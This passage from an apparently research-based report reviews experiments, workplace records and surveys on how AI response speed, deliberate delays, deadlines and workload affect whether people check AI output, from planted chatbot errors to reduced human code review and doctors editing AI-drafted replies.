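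These results seem to contradict those of Tan and colleagues, whose participants thought better of slower answers. Those participants found the chatbot's answers more thoughtful after a longer wait, and more useful after 9 seconds, but did not trust them more. This resolves part of the conflict, because people can find an answer thoughtful without being convinced that it is correct.

The rest probably depends on how hard the task looks. Efendić and colleagues found that 79% of people considered sales forecasting easy for an algorithm, while 81% considered it difficult for a human. When an algorithm is slow at an easy task, it looks as if something has gone wrong. In two further studies of 100 people each, the researchers varied the difficulty by saying that the forecaster had either nine or ten useful pieces of information or only one or two. When the forecast was difficult, people considered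 slow predictions more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they considered slow predictions less accurate in one study and saw no difference in the other. Advising a friend who wants to quit his job to become an artist looks difficult, so a pause before the chatbot's reply may seem appropriate.

The effect of a delay also depends on what other information people have. Participants in the forecasting studies had little besides response time by which to judge a prediction's quality. The football study supports this. American participants, who knew less about the English league, chose fast predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for British participants. In Park's visual tasks, people could look for themselves, so more time could improve their own judgment. That would explain why a delay raised their opinion of a good algorithm and lowered their opinion of a bad one.

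Expectations may also have changed, because people who use reasoning models have learned that a slower answer is often a better one. Few users of a forecasting program in 2020 had reason to believe that. Experience mattered even within a single session. When Efendić and colleagues showed people 12 football predictions that were all fast or all slow, the gap in ratings between fast and slow predictions grew from 0.44 points on the first to 0.78 on the last. An effect measured over half an hour may therefore fade or grow after months of use.

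A delay that a designer has added provides no information about how likely the answer is to be wrong. A reader who takes it for careful thought will check too little, while one who takes it for a malfunction will check more but spend some of that time on answers that were fine.

### Choosing whether to wait

Participants in most of these experiments had no choice about the delay. At work, people can give up on a slow tool and do the job themselves. *To Use or Not to Use* (Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) studied that choice in a painting game with 508 players. They had to fill a grid of 225 squares with the right colours, either by hand or with a tool that imitated generative AI. The tool took between 0 and 210 seconds and got between 0 and 75% of the squares wrong. Players then had to find and correct every mistake before they could finish.

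After trying both methods, people stated the longest wait they would accept for a given error rate and the highest error rate they would accept for a given wait. The researchers had timed everyone, so they could calculate the best answer for each person. One participant, for example, needed 180 seconds to fill the grid by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes. Using the tool would have saved time as long as the wait was under 130 seconds, but this person was willing to wait only 45 seconds.

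People chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate or both slow and inaccurate. When the wait and the error rate were moderate, they gave up on the tool too readily. They were too willing to use it when it was fast but got at least half the squares wrong, or accurate but very slow. Qiao and colleagues call this overreliance, meaning the use of a tool when working by hand would be quicker. Players could not finish the game by accepting a wrong output.

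The appeal of the fast, inaccurate tool is relevant to whether speed reduces checking because people may have underestimated how long it would take to find and correct so many mistakes. Someone who underestimates that time at work will have less time for checking than she planned. But the game can't show whether she would then skip the check, because every player had to correct everything. About a quarter of players also mentioned fun or effort as a reason for their choice, even though the instructions were to finish as fast as possible.

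Two thirds of the participants said they had estimated how long each method would take, and 39% mentioned a gut feeling about what was tolerable. One said that 30 seconds was the longest a person could wait without getting bored. Participants who made estimates chose about as well as those who did not. If many users have such a limit, a designer who adds a long pause will lose some of them, including some who would have benefited from waiting.

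### Adding a delay on purpose

The case for deliberate delay is strongest where users can form their own answer while they wait, as Park's participants could, but a blank pause doesn't ensure that they do. Asking people to commit to an answer first ensures that they have one, and lets quick thinkers continue before the full 30 seconds are up. In the meal experiment, the results of this approach were not significantly different from those of the wait. Tan and colleagues propose a lighter version, in which users see a question during the pause about what they expect the answer to include. They have not tested it, and forcing functions may work differently for long generated texts than for a choice between ingredients.

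Delay could also make a poor answer look carefully considered. Suppose the AI produces the false 12% in two seconds and the designer holds it back for another 18. The figure is no more reliable, but the employee may assume more work went into the briefing. Tan and colleagues found no rise in trust, so the danger may be small for a plain pause. But they cite other research in which people sometimes rated identical computer-generated images more highly after a longer wait, and in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust. People who know little about a subject are the least able to find mistakes, and Tan and colleagues warn that these people may also be more likely to trust slow answers too much.

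The rule for when a check is worth making also applies to delays. A delay saves the user time only by helping her catch errors she would otherwise have missed. It is worth adding if the chance of an error, multiplied by the increase in her chance of catching it and by the time the error would waste, exceeds the length of the delay. The table shows the smallest increase in her chance of catching an error, in percentage points, that would justify a 30-second delay.

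| Time lost if the error gets through | 5% of answers contain an error | 1% of answers contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 1 hour | 17 points | 83 points |
| 10 hours | 1.7 points | 8 points |

A delay on every answer would therefore waste a lot of time. For a trivial question, it would take more time than it saved even if it led the user to catch every mistake. For something like the bus briefing, where an error could take ten hours to undo, a very small improvement in checking would justify the delay. None of the experiments measured how much a pause improves the checking of a written document, so it is unclear whether a delay would achieve even that. A designer or employer who wanted to try one should limit it to the outputs that matter most.

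Waiting also takes time from other work. Someone who makes 40 requests a day would spend an extra 20 minutes waiting if each took 30 seconds longer. If the employee would do her 12-minute check of the briefing without being reminded, that would be a much better use of the time than 40 short pauses.

The pause can also come after the draft. If the system shows the briefing at once but doesn't let her send it for a minute, she can use that minute to open the spreadsheet and look up the 12%. She can also reconsider the recommendation, which she couldn't do before reading it. But because she has already seen the AI's answer, this arrangement does less to prevent anchoring.

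Agents are making much longer waits common. Tan and colleagues tested waits of up to 20 seconds, and Qiao and colleagues up to three and a half minutes, but a coding agent may work for half an hour or more. Few people will spend that long thinking about what the agent is going to produce. Qiao and colleagues recommend letting AI tools run in the background where possible, so that people can do other work. This avoids most of the lost time, but it probably also removes most of the benefit of waiting, because the user is no longer thinking about the task. The earlier flight simulator research is another reason for caution, because people missed more of an automated system's failures when they had other tasks to do. A user who returns from an hour of unrelated work may need to reread her own instructions before she can judge the result.

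The remaining objection is that an artificial wait can be dishonest. In the meal experiment, people saw a prepared list of suggestions after a timed wait, and no AI processed the image.

Companies have used similar delays on real customers. *Slower by Design*, a blog post that quotes another report, says the bank Wells Fargo slowed the eye scanner in its app because customers didn't realise it had worked. It also says the travel site Kayak slowed its searches so that people would believe it was working hard for them. These companies added delays to win trust, which is the opposite of encouraging people to check.

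Tan and colleagues point out that users cannot tell how long a system really needed. A staged pause can therefore lead them to credit the system with reasoning that never took place. The researchers recommend telling users when a designer has chosen the timing, or letting them control it.

Telling users that a delay is there to let them make their own estimate would probably not spoil its benefit. They can still make the estimate, and they lose only a false impression of the AI's effort. Letting them skip the delay is riskier, because they may well do so whenever they are in a hurry, which is also when they are most likely to miss a mistake.

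## Experiments that limit the time people have to decide

Several experiments have tested whether people in a hurry miss more mistakes, as seems likely. The researchers kept the AI's speed the same but gave users less time, either by setting a time limit for each decision or by giving them more work to get through. This matches the manager in the bus example who has learned that a draft takes a minute and now wants the briefing by five past eleven.

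These experiments can show what happens if fast output leads to shorter deadlines, but not whether it does, because the researchers set the deadlines themselves. The results would have been the same however long the AI took to prepare its advice.

### Puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked online workers to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule, for example, prescribed tranquilizers for an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and the player had to infer the low blood pressure from another rule. For each alien, two medicines worked, but one treated more of the symptoms. The AI recommended the better medicine about 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% of the time and a useless one 20% of the time. The researchers counted a choice as overreliance whenever the player followed the AI's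 recommendation and it was not the best medicine, so their measure includes choices of the weaker medicine, which still worked.

Some players saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Two clocks on the screen created the time pressure, one counting down the session and the other counting down a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. The 60-second clock turned red when it ran out, but players could keep thinking. Players without clocks had sessions of the same length.

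In the larger experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes, either with or without clocks throughout. A perfect score was 1, and the weaker medicine earned half a point.

| Help from the AI | Clocks | Followed advice that wasn't the best | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 0.66 | 86 |
| None | Yes | – | 0.51 | 44 |
| Advice first | No | 41% | 0.77 | 76 |
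| Advice first | Yes | 59% | 0.74 | 41 |
| Own answer first | No | 36% | 0.79 | 79 |
| Own answer first | Yes | 44% | 0.76 | 55 |

The time limits raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the advice before answering, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The rise was 8 points among people who had to answer before seeing it.

Scores barely fell in either group because the AI was usually right, so following it more often also meant taking more good advice. The time limits lowered scores far more among people who had no AI. People with both a time limit and AI scored higher than people with neither.

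People also finished more puzzles with the clocks. In 20 minutes, a player without clocks completes about 16 puzzles at 76 seconds each, and a player with clocks completes about 29 at 41 seconds each. If the AI's advice is poor on 40% of the puzzles, the player without clocks follows about three poor recommendations and the player with clocks about seven. But the player with clocks also earns about 22 points instead of 12. Whether the extra points justify following more poor recommendations depends on how much harm a poor prescription does.

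An earlier experiment with 159 people gave less clear results. Everyone played four five-minute sessions, with clocks in every other one. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Once people had played with clocks, they kept playing in much the same way after the clocks disappeared, seemingly because they had learned a fast way of doing the puzzles. If the same happens at work, a rushed week could leave people checking less afterward, although the experiment followed participants for only a few more minutes.

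Some players were much more prone to overreliance than others, and those who overrelied early in a session tended to do so later. In a group that received different kinds of help at random, the players most prone to overreliance scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first, and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other players did about as well either way, and were faster when the advice came first. Asking people to answer first may therefore be worth the time for some users but not others. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

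*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, also found higher average reliance on AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (following it completely), participants' reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether the extra reliance did any harm.

### A thirty-second limit and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

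*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used a time limit that people could not exceed, whereas players in the alien experiments could ignore the clock. Its three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. In each trial, a person tried to answer one question adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

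Most participants had a chatbot next to the question and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment had no time limit. Its 359 participants got 45.8% of the questions right without a chatbot, 71.0% when they could use one that gave the right answer, and 31.5% when they could use one that gave a wrong answer. Those with a chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

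Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of the work but keeps thinking about the result. However, their experiments measured people's answers, not how much they scrutinized the AI's. Someone who had already settled on ten cents would agree with a chatbot that gave the same answer, and the researchers would count that as surrender. Such cases can't explain the whole result, because people did worse with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot.

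In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| Questions answered correctly | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the question without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who used the chatbot once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who used it more often, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
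| People who used it more often, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit lowered scores in every row, partly because the researchers marked unfinished answers as wrong. As in the alien experiment, people who had both a deadline and good advice did better than people who had neither.

A direct comparison shows that people in this experiment did not accept more wrong answers under the time limit, though accounts of the experiment disagree on this. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% of the time with one. They also followed correct answers less often under the limit (67.4%, down from 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told good advice from bad.

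The claim that acceptance rose probably comes from a later analysis that pooled all three experiments. In that analysis, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (an odds ratio of 3.19, p = 0.044), though the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 10. But the analysis compared people who accepted a wrong answer only with people who rejected it and then got the question right. Under time pressure, the share who accepted the wrong answer rose only from about 76% to 80%. The share who rejected it and got the question right fell from about 18% to 6%, while the share who rejected it but still got the question wrong rose from about 6% to 14%.

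So the time limit had little effect on whether people rejected a wrong answer, but it made them much less likely to find the right one. That difference matters more in a test than in an office, where an employee who doubts the 12% fall in passenger numbers but has no time to find the true figure can delete the sentence.

Judging by the scores, people with less time may also have good reason to rely more on AI, even though doing so lets more errors through. Without a time limit, regular users of the chatbot would beat the average score on the question without AI if the chatbot was right more than about 44% of the time. With a 30-second limit, that threshold falls to about 35%. These figures are rough because people chose how often to use the chatbot.

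The third experiment had no time limit and tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But when the chatbot was wrong, the regular chatbot users among them got only 40.6% of the questions right, while people with the same rewards got 64.2% right without a chatbot.

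Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them worked. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also put money at stake, by threatening people with a loss. People spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they used the advice less well and their accuracy fell. This makes it more likely that the feedback accounted for much of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment, since people learned from it straight away that the chatbot was often wrong. If so, employers will find the result hard to copy, because raising the stakes is much easier than providing feedback like that.

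### What people do with extra time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied the time in smaller steps. The researchers asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, based on facts such as absences, weekly hours of study and past failures. Participants practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction shown. For eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases in which participants should be able to notice the error after the practice.

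Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The rejection rate rose on average by about one percentage point per extra second, but with so few participants the true increase could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, although the reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about roughly seven of those students too. Extra time seems to have helped mainly with errors that people already knew enough to recognise. An employee who has never seen the passenger figures would gain little from looking at the 12% for another 15 seconds, unless she used the time to open the spreadsheet.

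The participants also had to stay on each student until the time ran out, so the experiment tested a pause that comes after the AI's answer. The result is encouraging for such pauses, because people rejected more of the planted errors even though they had seen the AI's prediction from the start.

Because people can't give every decision plenty of time, Rastogi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount. Their rule gives the most time to cases in which the AI is least confident and the least time to cases in which it is most confident. This division is best if extra time improves decisions when the AI's confidence is low but not when it is high. In a second experiment, the rule, combined with an explanation, improved joint performance when the AI was both unsure and wrong. The rule can't help with errors that the AI states confidently, and it requires a meaningful confidence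 estimate.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first, then see the AI's suggestion and make a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision, so extra time doesn't always lead people away from the AI. The effect of shortening the time before the first answer depended on the task.

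Anchoring could explain both this result and the alien experiment's, though they look like opposites. Cao and colleagues' participants generally stuck to their first answers, and did so more when they had little time to reconsider. In the alien experiment, participants who saw the advice first started from the AI's answer and stayed closer to it when hurried. If anchoring is the explanation, a short deadline favours whichever answer came first. When an employee asks an AI for a draft before looking at the file, that is usually the AI's answer.

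However, time pressure led Haduong and Smith's participants to rely on the AI more, even though they also made a decision before they saw the advice. In the alien experiment, participants who answered before seeing the advice also overrelied on the AI slightly more when they were timed.

Reconsidering a judgment can help even when people have no AI and nothing to look up. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge true and false news headlines quickly while holding a pattern in memory, and then to judge each one again with no time limit. Reconsidering made them less likely to believe the false headlines but did not make them doubt the true ones. False headlines often contain something implausible that people can notice with a moment's thought. A false claim that bus passengers fell by 12% is plausible, so thinking about it for longer would probably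 not expose it.

### More customers in the queue

At work, time pressure often comes from the number of jobs waiting, as when a reviewer has more drafts to check in a day. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, created this kind of pressure in a simulated service job. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then recommended one of eight others. They could click a button to see an algorithm's recommendation. In the busiest version, described in an online appendix, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average. Pay depended on how much customers liked the joke and how soon they got it, including time spent in the queue, so a slow decision also reduced what the participant earned from every customer waiting.

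*Algorithm Reliance* reports that people were more willing to follow the algorithm when the queue was busier and when the algorithm was better. People with an algorithm served customers faster than people without one only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have earned them more in every version of the experiment. The University of Michigan's account of the research, *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, says there were roughly 400 participants and describes them as averse to using the algorithm to make fast decisions.

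The algorithm's pick was one click away, yet most groups that had it took about as long as people with no algorithm. This suggests that a quick answer doesn't by itself make people decide quickly. These groups may have spent some of that time comparing the pick with the customer's ratings, which would be a form of checking, or they may have just hesitated. People who had both a heavy load and a good algorithm worked especially fast in later rounds, as they came to follow its advice by default.

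Busy participants may have followed the algorithm more because they had seen it do well, rather than because they were rushed. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that the effect of a heavy load grew over time, because serving more customers gave people more experience with the algorithm and more feedback about it. Such learning would be no cause for concern when the algorithm was good enough to trust. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations, and those with the weaker one made slightly worse ones.

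This kind of learning depends on finding out how each decision turned out. Participants could see what they had earned from the last customer while they served the next. An employee who sends out 20 briefings a week and hears no complaints may also come to trust the AI, but a lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than the participants' earnings, because there may be errors that nobody noticed.

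### Deadlines at work

None of these experiments let people postpone a decision, ask a colleague or refuse the deadline. The employee who has to deliver a briefing by 11:05 could ask for another half hour, send it with the passenger figure marked as unchecked, or phone the finance office for the correct one. Any of these could stop the error even if she read no more carefully, so the experiments probably overstate the harm a short deadline does to someone who has such choices.

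Many people have fewer choices than she does. A new employee may not want to ask for more time on a draft that everyone knows took a minute to write, and the colleague she would have asked may also have a queue of drafts. A reviewer whose work arrives continuously can't postpone one job without delaying the next. The experiments may be more realistic for these people.

The experiments may also understate the effect of a deadline, because participants had most of what they needed on the screen. Ten seconds is enough to think a little about whether a student will pass. To check a briefing against a contract, the employee has to open the contract and find the right clause, and doing a third of that may be no use. If her check takes 12 minutes, cutting her time from 59 minutes to 30 need not affect it, but cutting it to five rules it out. The effect of a deadline depends on how long the check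 takes, so an experiment that gives people a few seconds on a puzzle can't show how short a deadline would have to be to prevent checking in a given job.

Swaroop and colleagues point out that their players were working on unfamiliar puzzles with nothing important at stake, and that nobody knows whether experts under time pressure would behave the same way. Someone who has handled bus contracts for ten years might spot a wrong figure in seconds, or she might be so used to accurate drafts that she no longer checks them.

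To refuse a deadline, someone must also know that it is too short. A manager who knows that the draft took a minute, but not that the check takes twelve, may set a deadline that leaves too little time for it. The employee can tell the manager how long the check takes, which is easier if she has timed it.

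## What usage records and surveys show about checking

Workplace records show how people check real work over months, with the colleagues and deadlines that most experiments leave out. Software companies have some of the most detailed records, because programmers do much of their checking inside the system that stores the code.

To change a program, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which shows her colleagues the lines she proposes to add or remove. A colleague can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it before someone merges it into the shared code. The system logs the time of every step, so researchers can count how many changes got a human review and measure how long each review took.

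### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analyses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

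The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The table below combines these shares with the growth in volume to give approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company had before.

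| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A colleague approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Colleagues commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. AI tools reviewed many of these. The share of pull requests that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Researchers have only begun to test how well such tools work.

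Programmers may also have read their AI-written code carefully before asking for a review, which the records would not show. Their own reading matters more than it did when they wrote the code themselves and so had thought about every line. If no colleague reviews AI-written code, it may be released without anyone having read it.

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Three commented reviews a month would not fill anyone's working time, so the typical reviewer had probably not run out of hours, although the pattern fits the earlier example of a reviewer dividing a fixed number of minutes among more drafts. She also had her own code to write, and the company's target counted merged pull requests, not reviews. Some reviewers may also have read the code carefully and found nothing to comment on.

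Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was in place, pull requests with the AI label were just as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. If fluent code had made reviewers less careful, fewer comments and faster merges would be more likely. Reviewers seem to have commented less on all code as the volume grew, whether or not AI had written it.

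The extra 20% may include time when nobody was reading, since a pull request can sit untouched for hours between the first comment and the final approval. The result also may not hold elsewhere. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that AI agents' pull requests merged faster than others, although reviewers accepted fewer of them.

Monperrus predicted that AI would lengthen review queues and weaken the checks, and at this company it did both. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a human comment went from first saved change to merge within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waits across all pull requests got shorter again, mainly because more of them skipped detailed human review. Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so the drop in human review was partly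 the company's decision.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues found few signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests they were busier in general rather than cleaning up more mistakes.

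None of this proves that checking did not decline. The merge rate measures how often changes get through review, so lax reviewing would also keep it high. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. With fewer people reading the code, problems may take longer to find. Some damage also appears slowly, such as code that works today but is hard to modify next year.

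The number of failures can also grow with output while the revert rate stays flat. At the company's level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, all pull requests to 1.8 times, and bug fixes to 2.6 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Other explanations are more reassuring. Human reviewers may never have caught many serious bugs, in which case the company lost little by reviewing less. The AI reviewers may have caught as many bugs as people used to, or the code itself may have improved. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to plant errors in pull requests, as Liu and colleagues did in their chatbot's answers, and count how many got through.

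### Review in open-source projects

Human review has also become less common in projects that anyone can contribute to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research on the code-sharing site GitHub, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. These were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review than the rest.

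That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that most of it came from a fairly small number of prolific people whose work got little review. Among the group the paper calls "fleet operators", which showed the strongest signs of automation, fewer than 30% of pull requests got a human review, down from about half in early 2024.

Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. Pull requests without traces of AI drew more comments at first, but their rate fell to about the same level as the others. Reviewing AI-written changes may have left reviewers with less attention for other code. But some of the apparently human code probably came from AI that left no trace, and people may write fewer comments per line when changes are longer.

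Open source also makes it easy to pass the checking on to someone else. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 to reduce low-quality reports and the work of validating them. Someone who submits a generated report without checking it saves time, but a maintainer then has to check it. The decision rule assumes that the person deciding whether to check bears the loss if she doesn't. When someone else bears it, she has much less reason to check, regardless of how fast her tools are.

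### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

Hospital systems record doctors' work to the second, so researchers can test whether time saved on writing goes into reading. In 2023, UC San Diego Health began giving some doctors AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. A draft usually appeared less than a minute after the patient's message, so it was probably ready before most doctors opened the message.

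In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get AI-drafted replies either immediately or three weeks later. They compared them with 70 colleagues who got no drafts during the study, and examined 10,679 replies in all. They measured reading time from when a doctor opened a message to when the doctor clicked a button to start a reply.

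| Median seconds spent reading | Three weeks before | First three weeks | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts straight away | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Drafts after three weeks | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| No drafts | 21 | 22 | 23 |

Drafts increased reading time by an estimated 21.8%, though the true figure could be from 5% to 41%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and replies were 17.9% longer. The drafts may not explain all of the extra reading time, because doctors in the delayed group also slowed down before they received any drafts.

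So the doctors read for longer, but they had saved little writing time to spend on reading. Reading time rose by only about five seconds on a typical message, which would not be enough to look through a patient's records. One of the drafts the researchers published is 103 words long and takes roughly 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so many doctors must have skimmed their drafts, ignored them or read them after clicking, when the system counted the time as writing.

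*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found that staff at a hospital in Groningen spent less time writing when they used the AI's draft but more time reading before they acted, so the total time was about the same. Results from other hospitals vary. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Stanford with 162 clinicians in which neither reading nor writing time changed.

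In most of these pilots, clinicians edited the AI's drafts or didn't use them. The Stanford clinicians used about 20% of the drafts. In another pilot, doctors used 17.5% of drafts at first, and sent or used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it.

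Many of the drafts had faults that a doctor could spot quickly. *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context. One San Diego draft told a patient with a sore elbow that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. Although the draft was instant, the doctor still did a context check, keeping only the first sentence, explaining that an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and asking the patient to come in for an examination.

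A doctor who edits a draft can still miss its errors, for example by warming up the tone of a reply but leaving a wrong dose in place. In the experiment mentioned earlier, doctors missed most of the planted errors. Missing such an error can be dangerous. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of AI drafts answering cancer patients' questions posed a risk of severe harm or death.

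Doctors seem to change less when AI writes up a visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of a tool that listens to the visit and drafts the note. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They may still have checked the untouched notes, since they could compare each one with their recent memory of the visit.

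Individual doctors changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words in their drafts. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). The doctors all used the same kind of tool, so its speed is unlikely to explain these differences. Personal habits, the needs of each specialty and the quality of the drafts are more plausible reasons.

### Whether people question polished documents less

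For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of checking in what people typed to Claude in 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026. AI models recorded whether each conversation included any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal or questioning an answer. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, an app or code.

Users in these conversations gave more direction at the start. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

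Anthropic suggests that people may see less reason to question polished work because it looks finished. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a screen, or that people may check the results elsewhere by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning may not count as verification.

It is hard to say how speed would affect these results. A document usually takes longer to generate than a chat answer, so if slow responses made people careful, they should have questioned documents more. But the document is probably generated faster relative to the time a person would need to write it.

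The sample also leaves out many of the people who check least, such as those who took the first answer and left, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers, and these users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic therefore advises people to keep the conversation going. That may help, but a longer conversation also gives people more chances to question the reasoning, and people who are already critical may talk for longer.

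### What people say about their own checking

Survey results depend heavily on the question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked.

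Their own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, seems much more encouraging. Among the 187 who used AI, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did.

The results are similar when people who check selectively are counted among those who rely on some AI answers without checking them. On that count, 62% of the participants did so, close to the 66% in the KPMG survey. Someone could use the same participants' responses to claim either that nine in ten people verify AI output or that six in ten don't always verify it.

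Developers gave similar answers in a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. SRLabs reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked their AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Sonar benefits if this gap looks alarming. Full trust is a very high standard, and many developers would not fully trust their own code either. Someone who doubts all code a little could still sensibly skip checking a change to a button's colour.

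In the German-language survey, a quarter of the participants said that whether they checked an answer depended on the likely consequences of a mistake. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put that trust at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Another, whose approach was close to the decision rule, was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a large impact, if she knew too little to judge it herself, or if it seemed illogical.

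Some participants relied mainly on whether an answer seemed strange, which lets plausible mistakes through. People who check this way may believe they check whenever they need to.

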